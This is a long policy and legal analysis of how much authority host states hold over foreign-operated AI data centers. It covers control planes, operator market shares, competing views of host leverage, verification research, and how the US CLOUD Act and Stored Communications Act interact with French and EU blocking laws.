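# What a host state can see and enforce inside foreign-operated AI data centers

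## What stands on the host's territory and who controls each part

An AI data center is a building or campus housing specialized chips that train AI models or run finished ones for users. Foreign companies, most of them American, run a large share of the sites outside the United States. A site's host state is the country where it is located. The operator is the company that runs the machines and controls access to them, whoever owns the building. The operator's home state is the country where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. When Microsoft runs a data center in Singapore, Microsoft is the operator, Singapore is the host state and the United States is the home state. The companies, universities and ministries that rent computing from Microsoft there are its customers.

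Governments seek these data centers for jobs, investment and faster service to local users. Many also expect hosting to give them authority over AI. India's data center policy ties domestic hosting to the national interest, and the European Commission describes data centers on European soil as essential to European sovereignty. Whether hosting gives governments that authority depends on what the site contains and who can access each part.

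### Training, inference, weights and FLOP

A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who can read the weights can copy the model and run it elsewhere. Copying costs almost nothing, even when the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

During training, the chips process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the model's weights a little after each batch to improve its predictions. A large run occupies thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months.

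Inference is the use of the finished model. The chips compute an answer to a user's request from weights that no longer change. One server can often handle a request alone, so a provider can move inference to another country far more easily than it can move a training run.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it uses. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts systems trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, which corresponds to a training cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Frontier models use far more than 10²³ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when training, so one chip would need about three years to reach 10²³, and a thousand working at full speed would need a little over a day.

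### Seven layers

| Layer | Usual owner | Who can reach it | Where those people usually are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Operator, local developer or specialist landlord | Guards, technicians, inspectors | Host state |
| Power and cooling | Grid company outside the fence, site owner inside it | Grid engineers, facility staff | Host state |
| Network links | Telecom carriers, sometimes the operator | Carrier engineers, the operator's network team | Both |
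| Chips and servers | Operator, or a tenant renting space | Technicians by hand, administrators by remote login | Technicians in the host state, administrators often abroad |
| Control plane | Operator | Engineers with the right credentials | Often the home state |
| Customer workloads | Customer | The customer, and in part the operator | Anywhere |
| Model weights | AI developer | The developer's staff, and possibly whoever administers the server | Usually the developer's own country |

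The top rows cover matters familiar to any government, which grants the planning permission, licenses the grid company and the carriers, and can summon the people who work there. It has less control over the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the hyperscalers, the few firms that run computing on the largest scale, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These firms are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI also notes in *Data on AI Chip Owners* that most of the companies that develop the leading models do not own the chips they use. The firm whose model is running is therefore often not the firm that owns the servers, and both may be foreign to the host.

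The control plane is the software through which the operator starts, stops, assigns and monitors machines. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a service called IAM checks every operation against stored identities and policies before allowing or refusing it, according to AWS documentation. An administrator with enough rights in that system can operate a server on another continent, while a technician standing beside the server without those rights can do little except unplug it.

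The Cloud Security Alliance wrote in *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* that all of AWS's ordinary regions rely on a control plane in the United States. AWS's account is more mixed. The company describes IAM as a region-based service, while AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* places the control plane for Route 53, which directs internet traffic to the right servers, in a single American region. Machines around the world answer Route 53's queries. Dependence on the United States therefore varies by service, and a host state would have to ask about each one.

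If a government cut a site's connection to a control plane abroad, existing jobs might continue for some time while the operator lost the ability to end them. Engineers design clouds so that machines already running keep working without the control plane. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* gives the example of EC2, Amazon's service for renting machines, whose control plane can fail or shut off without affecting running machines.

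Some host states have obtained a separate control plane. AWS divides its regions into partitions, each with its own identity and access management (IAM) system, and its regions in China form one of them, according to AWS's *Partitions*. In January 2026 Amazon opened another partition for the European Union. Its staff live in the EU, including those who control access to the buildings, and Amazon promised "zero operational control outside of EU borders" in its launch announcement. The Cloud Security Alliance found one remaining tie to the United States, corporate ownership, which matters a good deal legally.

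The operator knows more about customer workloads than the host state does, but less than the customer. Cloud companies keep billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this information is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much computing a job used. It does not show what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, and checking either requires direct access to the customer's code and data. Model weights are the hardest to access, and confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps them encrypted in memory, is designed to keep out even the company running the machine.

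### Three ways to arrange a site

In a hyperscaler's own cloud region, a single company controls the servers and the control plane and rents capacity to many customers. A region is a cluster of linked data centers. Customers choose one when they rent machines, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud all run regions in Singapore and India, according to the country table in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). The host state deals with one company, which holds an account record for every customer, many of them abroad.

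Customers who buy answers from a model have less say over location than those who rent machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a setting that, at the time, gave Anthropic's customers only two choices, confining inference to the United States or allowing it anywhere in the world. A host state could thus gain or lose inference work when customers change this setting, without any equipment crossing its border.

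In colocation, a landlord rents out space in a building and supplies the electricity, cooling and locks, while tenants bring their own servers and manage them remotely. The landlord is the easiest party for a host government to find, but it typically has no login to the machines. It knows the tenant's name and power use. The tenant may in turn rent its servers to someone else without the landlord knowing who.

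Some campuses serve a single AI developer. Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that two very large data centers built by Amazon and Anthropic hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in total. On such a campus, the host knows whose work is running but not whether the chips are training a new model or serving an old one, and the operator has a strong commercial interest in keeping its only customer happy. Sometimes the developer is also the operator, so there is no independent company to keep records. Heim and colleagues want providers' duties to cover that case too, so that an AI company cannot escape them by calling its computing internal.

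### A legal claim and the power to act on it

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two main grounds on which states claim authority over a data center. The host state's claim rests on the territorial principle, under which a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The operator's home state has a claim over the same data center under the nationality principle, because a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Both the United States, through the CLOUD Act, and China require their companies to hand over data on a valid government demand, wherever they store it.

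A host state has a practical advantage in regulating machines on its own territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a law aimed at machines in another country is hard to enforce and that other states may contest it. They suggest that hosting could give leverage to governments that have neither the leading AI developers, as the United States does, nor a market those developers need, as the European Union does.

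Richardson and colleagues are more doubtful, because several governments can hold valid claims to one site at the same time. Which government prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, reach a similar view from industrial data on 47 countries and territories. They record activities linked to a country's own firms separately from those that take place on its territory. Switzerland has nine positions in the AI supply chain through its firms and one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its firms and four on its territory. They write that neither kind of link is enough on its own to establish government control.

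A host state can have undisputed authority over a data center building but very little over the logins, user requests and model weights that pass in and out of it across the border. Political theorists call a state's ability to regulate flows of information, goods, people and money across its borders interdependence sovereignty, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies this idea to AI.

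A host state's control over a data center can mean three separate powers, which are learning which customer is running what, ordering the operator to act under threat of a penalty, and stopping a computation. Suppose a ministry wants to halt one foreign customer's training run in a shared cloud. The operator could identify the customer from its account records, and an engineer at the control plane, perhaps in Seattle, could end the job. The ministry can't do either itself. It can cut the electricity, but that would also stop the work of every bank and hospital in the same building that has no backup elsewhere.

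The ministry can order the operator to monitor its customers and enforce rules on them. Heim and colleagues compare this to governments requiring airlines to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. They propose that cloud companies likewise secure their sites, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. But an airline checks passports at a gate inside the country, while a cloud operator may keep both its records and the people able to act on them elsewhere. In that case, whether the operator complies with the host government depends on how much it has to lose by refusing.

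### Who operates the sites

Nobody publishes a full register of the world's AI data centers and their operators, so researchers compile their own from public sources. Richardson and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about each of 193 countries, then followed the results to news reports, government announcements and industry sources and checked each entry by hand. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States and some only planned. Few owners disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment value, which totaled $360 billion, as a stand-in for computing capacity.

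| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese firms in China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American firms run fewer than one in five projects, but these account for nearly half the total value because they are larger on average. Among projects that public sources link to AI, the American share of value rises to 56%.

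The bottom row, which covers unidentified operators, is the weak point. American firms hold about three quarters of the value with a known operator. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-run share of all value at roughly 53%, but that includes Chinese companies' data centers inside China, where they are domestic. Without those, the share is about 49%. If every unidentified operator turned out to be local, domestic firms would have a slight majority, but this cannot be determined from the sample. The definition of an operator is also broad, covering any company that runs a data center's operations or provides cloud services there. The starting list therefore includes both AWS and Equinix, which is mainly a landlord, though the two give a host state access to very different things.

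Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's data center capacity American jurisdiction might reach. They take an industry estimate that 54% of capacity stands in the United States and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives about 76%. They warn that this figure may be too high because Chinese investment is poorly documented. The figure measures potential legal claims, and its data were almost two years old when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

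Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, instead counted the cloud regions of nine providers with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. Of 225 regions, 132 offered AI chips. These regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The other nine had only hardware for inference.

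The Decoder reported in *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* that American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The United States hosted 26 of the regions, so American companies ran at least 61 abroad. The European Union hosted 27, and because European companies ran only six regions in total, American or Chinese companies ran at least 21 of those. Hawkins and colleagues did not count small local providers and acknowledge that these may add meaningfully to their home markets.

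A more serious defect of counting regions is that a region with a few dozen chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, for the earlier census on which this one builds, and none would or could say how many chips a region had. The OECD now runs an automated version that sorts chips by whether they can train models, adapt existing ones or only run them. It too records which chips are for rent but not how many. These counts leave out companies' private clusters, and they would also leave out a campus closed to the public.

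Customs records are a better guide to quantity. Epoch AI uses them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other host states together. The records show which country the chips went to, but not who operates them there.

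## Three views of how much authority hosting gives

Writers on foreign-run data centers disagree over whether the country where the chips are matters more than the company that operates them. On the territorial view, the host state has real power because the site depends on its land, grid and courts. On the nominal view, hosting gives the state little authority because the operator answers to its home state and runs the machines from abroad. A smaller, more technical group holds the measurement view, that instruments could let a host check what the operator tells it.

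Most of these writers are advising Washington or designing inspections for treaties between rival powers, so their arguments apply only partly to host countries like Malaysia or Norway.

### Territory gives real power

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make the fullest case for hosting in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper. They want democracies to build more AI data centers, and they see influence as one of the benefits. A host government can tax the operator, make it work with local partners and require it to keep certain data in the country. They argue that a government can oversee and bargain with a company more easily when the company has invested heavily in the country than when it sells its services from abroad. They think the countries where the leading developers are based have the first claim on setting AI rules, but they expect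 hosts to have a substantial say too, including over which safety evaluations a model must pass and which uses are off limits.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model suggests where a host's bargaining power might come from, though they built it to explain where companies invest. A typical 100-megawatt data center in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late reduces that value by about $550 million, a larger loss than if the electricity price doubled. Getting from project approval to running chips takes from about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany. Permits and grid connections account for much of the delay, and governments influence both. The researchers write that a government that can speed them up has a lot of freedom to shape the bargain.

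Once the site is running, the host can threaten to interrupt it. At full capacity the same data center brings in nearly $200 million a month, about what the operator would lose in sales if it were closed for a month. The operator could respond by leaving and taking its chips and servers, which make up about 80% of the initial investment and can be moved by truck. But they need another building with power, and operators replace them every three to six years. Chips that waited two years for a new site would lose between a third and two thirds of their working lives. A company with spare room elsewhere would lose much less, so the threat is weaker against Microsoft than against a small cloud firm with a single campus.

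Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil producers' organization. They think even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing would give a country or bloc influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. The European Union has less than 5% by their count, so it might qualify. Hosts differ from oil states in that oil states can usually cut production by instructing a company they own, whereas a host would have to either force a foreign company to stop or cut off its electricity.

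American security analysts make much the same argument as a warning. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens a nine-month research project on the subject. Brookings points out that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' laws may not match American interests. If much of the American AI industry came to rely on foreign sites, their hosts could gain "structural leverage" in a diplomatic dispute, and the cost of moving would make that leverage hard to escape. Brookings compares this to the world's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories, though it doubts that data centers will ever be that concentrated.

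These analysts would prefer hosts to have no such leverage, which makes their belief in it more credible. But the Brookings paper is a research agenda, and it cites no case of a host using its position this way. Its main incident is the Iranian drone attack of March 2026, which damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East. Because the attacker was a third country, the attack showed how easy data centers are to damage but is little evidence of what a host can make an operator do.

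In *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies. Egan warns that if energy shortages drove American companies to build abroad, the shift would "hollow out America's compute advantage". Egan worries particularly about the Emirates, which might gather enough computing power to overtake the United States and stop needing it as a partner. For Australia, Egan suggests a site modeled on Pine Gap, a secret joint facility that the two countries established by treaty in 1966 and that the US government maintains and operates. Egan evidently thinks a host has real leverage but may sign much of it away.

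President Trump may go further. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported on November 23 that Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centers abroad. A ban would end bargaining over new American sites and leave hosts with whatever influence they have over existing ones.

### The authority is nominal

Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede to their opponents that a data center Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated, and that Kenya does not automatically control the models developers train there. They also acknowledge that AI systems need frequent updates, so a model running on local machines falls behind once its provider stops supplying new versions.

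Holders of the nominal view consider these concessions the most important evidence. Richardson and colleagues, who compiled the list of 775 data center projects, call operators "jurisdictional hooks" because the nationality principle lets a home state act through them abroad. A home state that wants a record kept or a customer checked in another country can order its own company to do it. They recommend that Washington use this method alongside export controls, since it works on chips that have already left the United States. They write that for a host whose most important sites are American-run, following American rules may be "less a matter of choice than a result of structural reliance".

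A host might escape one home state's control by also hosting operators from another, but few hosts seem able to. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Their count ended in 2024 and is either out of date or incomplete, because it omits Malaysia. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh 2026) describes Malaysia as hosting both Amazon and Alibaba so that it can turn to one if the other's government threatens to cut it off. But this may put data in Malaysia within reach of two foreign legal systems.

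A home state could also use its companies in secret. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) opens with a recollection by Simeon Gilding, who once ran signals intelligence and offensive cyber operations at the Australian Signals Directorate. His team asked what it could do with powers like those in China's 2017 intelligence law if it could direct a company that supplied 5G equipment to other countries' phone networks. The team concluded that it could do a great deal and that "no one would know". By the time anyone objected, it would be too late to undo billions of dollars of investment.

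A cloud operator has more access than an equipment supplier because it runs the machines every day. But the concern that a home state could use this access fits Chinese law better than the CLOUD Act, the best-known American law on such access. Huynh explains that Chinese law obliges firms to help with state intelligence work, including abroad, while the CLOUD Act is about disclosing data.

Gilding thinks sunk investment locks in the host, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it locks in the operator. The difference may depend on who paid for the equipment. Phone companies buy their own 5G equipment, so the country that has installed it bears the cost of removing it. In a hyperscaler's own cloud region, the operator has paid for the servers, so it has the most to lose from a dispute. Many newer projects look more like the 5G case. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) report in *The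 Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries, often with the national telecom company as its partner. Switching to another chipmaker later would mean rewriting large amounts of code.

To support the nominal view, Huynh draws on the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who argued in 1999 that states often have one kind of sovereignty without another. Ottoman rulers in the nineteenth century held full legal title to their territory while foreign creditors collected their customs revenue. Huynh's modern example is India, which in February 2026 required large platforms to run automated tools that catch illegal material. In July the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly carried paid advertisements leading users to images of child sexual abuse. Within a day, the government ordered Meta,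 Instagram's owner, to disable the content and explain itself. In Huynh's reading, India's legal authority exceeded its control of the systems. The case also shows that a host may be able to issue an order quickly and still depend on journalists to learn that one is needed.

### "Sovereignty" as a product

American companies have responded to these worries by selling sovereignty, a trade that the online magazine Tech Policy Press calls "sovereignty as a service". Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed what Microsoft, Google, AWS, Nvidia and OpenAI offer, and sorted the cloud products by how far the American company steps back:

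| Arrangement | Who runs it | What still ties the host to the American company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with added controls, such as keys that the customer holds | The American company | US law continues to apply to the operator |
| Partner-operated cloud, such as S3NS in France, which runs on Google's technology | A local company | The technology comes from the American company |
| Disconnected cloud for defense and similar uses | Cleared local staff | Uncertain; some analysts fear that a remote shutdown remains possible |

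Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that the added controls do not remove American jurisdiction, since a company would not need to fight an order that could not reach it. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, November 2026) describes a guide that graded seven hyperscalers on control, none of which had a solution to the CLOUD Act.

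Partner-operated clouds are harder to reconcile with the nominal view. S3NS belongs mostly to the French defense company Thales, and Meinhardt and colleagues accept that a local operator can block foreign demands for data. France got this arrangement by setting a demanding security standard that companies wanted to meet, which is roughly how a host succeeds under the territorial view. But Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products mostly "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A company can also change its plans, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate data center project in Britain.

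Encryption can also make it harder for a host state to oversee AI. S&P Global, a financial information company, calls encryption and key management crucial to sovereignty because they keep the data's owner in control, but that owner is often a foreign customer. If an AI developer rents machines in Singapore and holds its own keys, the encryption that keeps the cloud company out of its data also keeps out the government of Singapore.

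Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* concludes that a company or state that controls the computing can disregard a government's rules when they matter most, unless that government has some capacity of its own to fall back on. It proposes that countries pool a modest amount of computing, enough to make dependence on foreign providers reversible.

Washington sees the same dependence as an opportunity. Egan argues that the nation that leads in deploying computing worldwide will have critical leverage over the rules for its use, and recommends that American companies supply partner countries with computing below the most advanced level. Egan therefore belongs to both camps, seeing foreign hosts as a threat to the United States when they have the most advanced training sites and as subject to its influence when they have ordinary ones.

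### Measurement could make the authority real

Work on AI verification began with the problem of rival states that want to limit AI but do not trust one another. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a data center's declared computing matches its description and follows the rules, and that nobody is secretly doing large-scale computing, in either a known data center or a hidden one.

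Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence that could reveal cheating: security features inside the chips, taps on the links between chips, sensors that record physical quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide a largely independent check, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. This would help a host state, which now knows mainly what the operator chooses or is forced to report. Instruments would give it something to compare those reports with.

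Researchers have started work on monitoring tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record traffic between a data center and the outside world for later checking. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200 chip. Some of the recordings include training runs hidden inside workloads declared as inference, a kind of cheating a host would want to catch.

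Proponents of this view acknowledge that much is still missing. Baker and colleagues expect the chip features, taps and sensors to be vulnerable to circumvention until substantial further research is done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that software can accurately identify types of computation in a cooperative cloud, but that nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that the size of a site's electricity load is not enough to identify it as an AI data center, since smelters and cryptocurrency mines can draw as much.

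Hosting a data center helps a state use whistleblowers and interviews, neither of which needs new technology. The technicians live in the host state, and its courts can protect those who come forward. But the technicians may not know much if the administrators who assign the work are in another country.

The measurement view also depends on some of the power that hosts have under the territorial view. Baker and colleagues imagine devices that both sides have vetted, inside buildings that inspectors can enter. Someone has to persuade or order the operator to admit the inspectors and devices. Without the operator's consent, a host can still take readings at the grid connection and from the telecom carriers, but these are much farther from the chips.

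It also matters who gets the readings. Egan favors mechanisms in the chips that would let exporters verify where the chips are, as a defense against smuggling. Those measurements would benefit Washington. A host that accepted such chips without a share of the data would learn nothing new, and the home state could watch it more easily.

### Seven disputed questions

The three views lead to different predictions on seven questions.

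| Question | Territorial view | Nominal view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| If host and home state give conflicting orders, whose prevails? | The host's, at least for the site, because the operator has staff and assets there | The home state's, because it can punish the parent company | Depends on detection; a host that can catch disobedience has a better chance |
| What do US export licences reserve for Washington? | Control over the sale; the host governs the chips after delivery | A lasting say over who uses the chips | Conditions that host and home state could check with the same instruments |
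| Can a host tie a computation to a customer in a shared cloud? | Yes, by ordering the operator to hand over its records | Only if the operator cooperates | In part, by checking the records against taps and signed statements from chips |
| What does power use reveal? | The size and activity of a site, enough to tax and license it | Very little about who is computing what | The kind of computation, if the sensors are close enough to the chips |
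| What does encryption withhold? | Little, because a court can penalize whoever refuses to unlock the data | Everything of value, when the keys are abroad | The contents, though the same hardware could prove facts about them |
| What does seizure achieve? | A threat serious enough that the host rarely has to carry it out | Possession of machines without the weights or the software to run them | A penalty, which works only if the host can detect violations |
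| What have past access mandates produced? | Real access, because companies complied to keep their business | Local copies of data under foreign control | Compliance where someone could check it, and paperwork elsewhere |

Most cases of compliance do not help distinguish these views. All three predict that an operator will pay its taxes and obey the building code, and that it will answer a host's request for records if its home state does not object. The useful evidence comes from cases in which obeying the host hurts the operator at home, or in which the operator has both a chance and a good reason to cheat.

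Much of the host's authority over encryption and seizure depends on which people it can reach. The territorial view relies on penalties, which work only on people able to comply. A court can jail a local technician for withholding a key, but if the only copy is in Seattle, the technician cannot hand it over. The court would then have to threaten the company's property or local business. How well that threat works depends on how much the property or business is worth compared with the customers the company would lose by giving up the key.

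Hosting may also give a state a different amount of authority over training than over inference. According to Brookings, companies have much more freedom over where to put training than inference, which benefits from being close to users. A host with many paying users therefore has some leverage over inference, even though the software could run elsewhere. To attract a training campus, a host can offer little besides power, money and speed. But once the campus is running, rebuilding it in another country would be slow and expensive for the operator.

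## When the operator's home state gives a conflicting order

In December 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which made American demands apply regardless of where the server is. An operator can therefore be penalized at home for refusing such a demand, or by the host state for complying with it.

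### What the CLOUD Act lets Washington demand

The Act amended the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs when companies must disclose their customers' data and when they must not. The central sentence is in section 2713 of the US criminal code, published by govinfo as *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. It requires a provider to hand over customer data covered by a valid American demand if the data is in the provider's "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States.

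The duty falls on providers that let users send and receive messages, and on those that offer the public storage or processing by computer, such as a cloud company that rents out AI chips. A developer that runs a campus solely for its own models offers the public nothing there, so prosecutors would have to use an ordinary subpoena or search warrant. The company must also be subject to American jurisdiction. Every American firm is, and a foreign firm may be if it does enough business in the United States.

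Courts usually find that a company has control of data if it has the legal right or the practical ability to get it. An American parent can normally instruct a subsidiary it owns outright, which is why the Cloud Security Alliance treated corporate ownership as the remaining American tie in Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud. Google would have a better argument that it lacks control of data at S3NS, because Thales owns most of it.

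govinfo's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* contains the rules prosecutors must follow for each kind of data. For the contents of communications, prosecutors in practice get a warrant, which requires convincing a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For usage records, they need a court order and specific facts showing that the records are relevant. For a customer's name, address and means of payment, they need only a subpoena, which no judge has to approve in advance. These demands concern particular accounts in criminal investigations and don't give Washington a continuous feed from the data center. American intelligence agencies operate under a separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

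A provider can ask an American court to cancel or narrow a demand for contents when foreign law forbids the disclosure, but it must apply within 14 days. It must also reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that complying would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act executive agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. As EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026) summarizes the test, the judge then weighs both governments' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether it could be obtained in a less damaging way.

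For every other country, the provider has to rely on comity, the older practice in which judges consider foreign law at their discretion. A provider may tell a qualifying government about a demand for the contents of an account held by one of that country's nationals or residents, even when an American court has forbidden the provider to reveal that the demand exists. Other host states have no such channel and may never learn of the demand.

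The Act does not change the host's powers. The host can still inspect the building, tax it, and order the operator to produce the same records. Because data can be copied, both governments may obtain the records. The two orders conflict only when one government forbids what the other requires.

### What American law stops an operator from giving the host

The Stored Communications Act also creates a conflict in the opposite direction, because section 2702 forbids companies that serve the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications, apart from listed exceptions. The exceptions include US warrants, but they cover a foreign court's order only if it comes under an executive agreement. An operator that obeys a foreign order without that protection risks lawsuits in which each affected customer can claim at least $1,000.

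The rule for records is much looser. Section 2702 restricts giving them to a "governmental entity", which the statute defines as an American federal, state or local body. This law therefore lets an American operator tell a foreign regulator who rented a cluster, for how many hours and how they paid, though the privacy law of the host or the customer's country may still apply. This is awkward for a host that wants to oversee AI, because it can lawfully get records that suggest a large training run but not the underlying data.

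A host can ask for contents through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which the US Justice Department seeks an American warrant on the host's behalf. In 2013 a presidential review group found that these requests took an average of about ten months, by which time most training runs would be over. Consent may be quicker, since the ban does not apply when the customer agrees to disclosure. A host could require foreign-run clouds to put that consent in their contracts. Nobody seems to have tried this for AI, and a customer might argue in an American court that consent given as a condition of service was not lawful.

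It is also unclear whether section 2702 applies to data stored abroad. In *Suzlon v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Act protects foreigners' emails stored in the United States, but it expressly left open whether the Act covers documents stored elsewhere. In a 2009 case against Yahoo, a lower court had declined to apply the law to disclosures in China. In 2018 Congress extended the Act's duty to disclose to data held abroad, but it did not add similar wording to the ban on disclosure in section 2702. A host state with the servers on its territory can therefore reasonably argue that American law does not stop a local employee from copying the data. The argument is weaker if the only people able to retrieve the data are in Seattle, because the disclosure would then take place in the United States.

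The United Kingdom and Australia have executive agreements with the United States, in force since October 2022 and January 2024, that let their authorities send orders directly to American companies instead of using the treaty process. Britain sent about 20,000 orders in the first two years, while the United States sent 63 to British companies. Orders must concern serious crime and identify a specific person, account or device, and they may not target Americans or people in the United States. British police could use an order to read a suspect's prompts, but an AI regulator could not use one for routine inspections of training data.

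An agreement can also require the host to give up some of its authority. Salgado (2025), who formerly handled government demands at Google, objected in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits* to foreign officials deciding in secret proceedings how secure American products should be. He wants Congress to strengthen the CLOUD Act and Washington to sign more agreements. In *Letter on Canadian spying bill*, Senator Wyden's office asks the US government to use its ongoing negotiations with Canada to prohibit Canadian orders that would make American companies re-engineer their products. Canada might have to give up such powers to get an agreement, though the CLOUD Act itself doesn't remove them.

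The European Union has also been negotiating with Washington, without a result so far. Meanwhile, it has adopted a law similar to the CLOUD Act, the e-Evidence Regulation. Since August 18, 2026, the regulation has let prosecutors in one member state order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce data wherever the provider keeps it. When an order covers contents that an American company holds in the United States, it conflicts with section 2702. Under the regulation, a European court weighs the conflict, much as an American court would.

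### Where weights, prompts and logs fall

Congress wrote these rules for email and rented storage, so how they apply to AI is partly guesswork and often depends on who owns the material.

| Material | Can Washington demand it under the CLOUD Act? | Does section 2702 stop an American operator from giving it to the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and usage logs | Yes | No |
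| Prompts and the model's answers | Probably, with a warrant | Probably, unless the data's location abroad exempts it |
| Training data that a customer uploaded | Probably, with a warrant | Probably, with the same doubt |
| Weights that a customer trained or stored on rented machines | Probably, but untested | Probably, but untested |
| Weights and training data belonging to the operator itself | No, though an ordinary subpoena or search warrant could reach them | No, though export rules might |

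American investigators already seek prompts this way. In 2025 they obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over information about a ChatGPT user they had identified by particular prompts. But the statute's protection for stored data is written for providers that use the data only to store or process it for the customer. A chatbot company that also trains on its users' conversations may fall outside that part of the law, although it might still count as a messaging service.

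Weights fit less easily, since nobody wrote them as a message. But the Act covers material that a provider's computers create by processing what a customer sent in, and weights trained on rented chips arguably match that description. If they do, a host state that orders an American cloud company to surrender a customer's model would be asking it to break American law. If the operator developed the model itself, the weights are company property and the Act doesn't protect them.

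### The host's counter-laws

France has had a blocking statute since 1968 and strengthened it in 1980. It forbids people and companies in France to give foreign authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information when disclosure could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. A separate clause forbids anyone to collect or send such information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except as a treaty allows. Companies that receive a request must report it to SISSE, the government's economic security office. Individuals who break the law risk six months in prison and an €18,000 fine, and companies risk a €90,000 fine. The best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, led to a €10,000 fine for a lawyer.

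Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The article still allows transfers on the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. Some companies argue that these grounds let them answer American warrants, but the European data protection authorities interpret them narrowly. An unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

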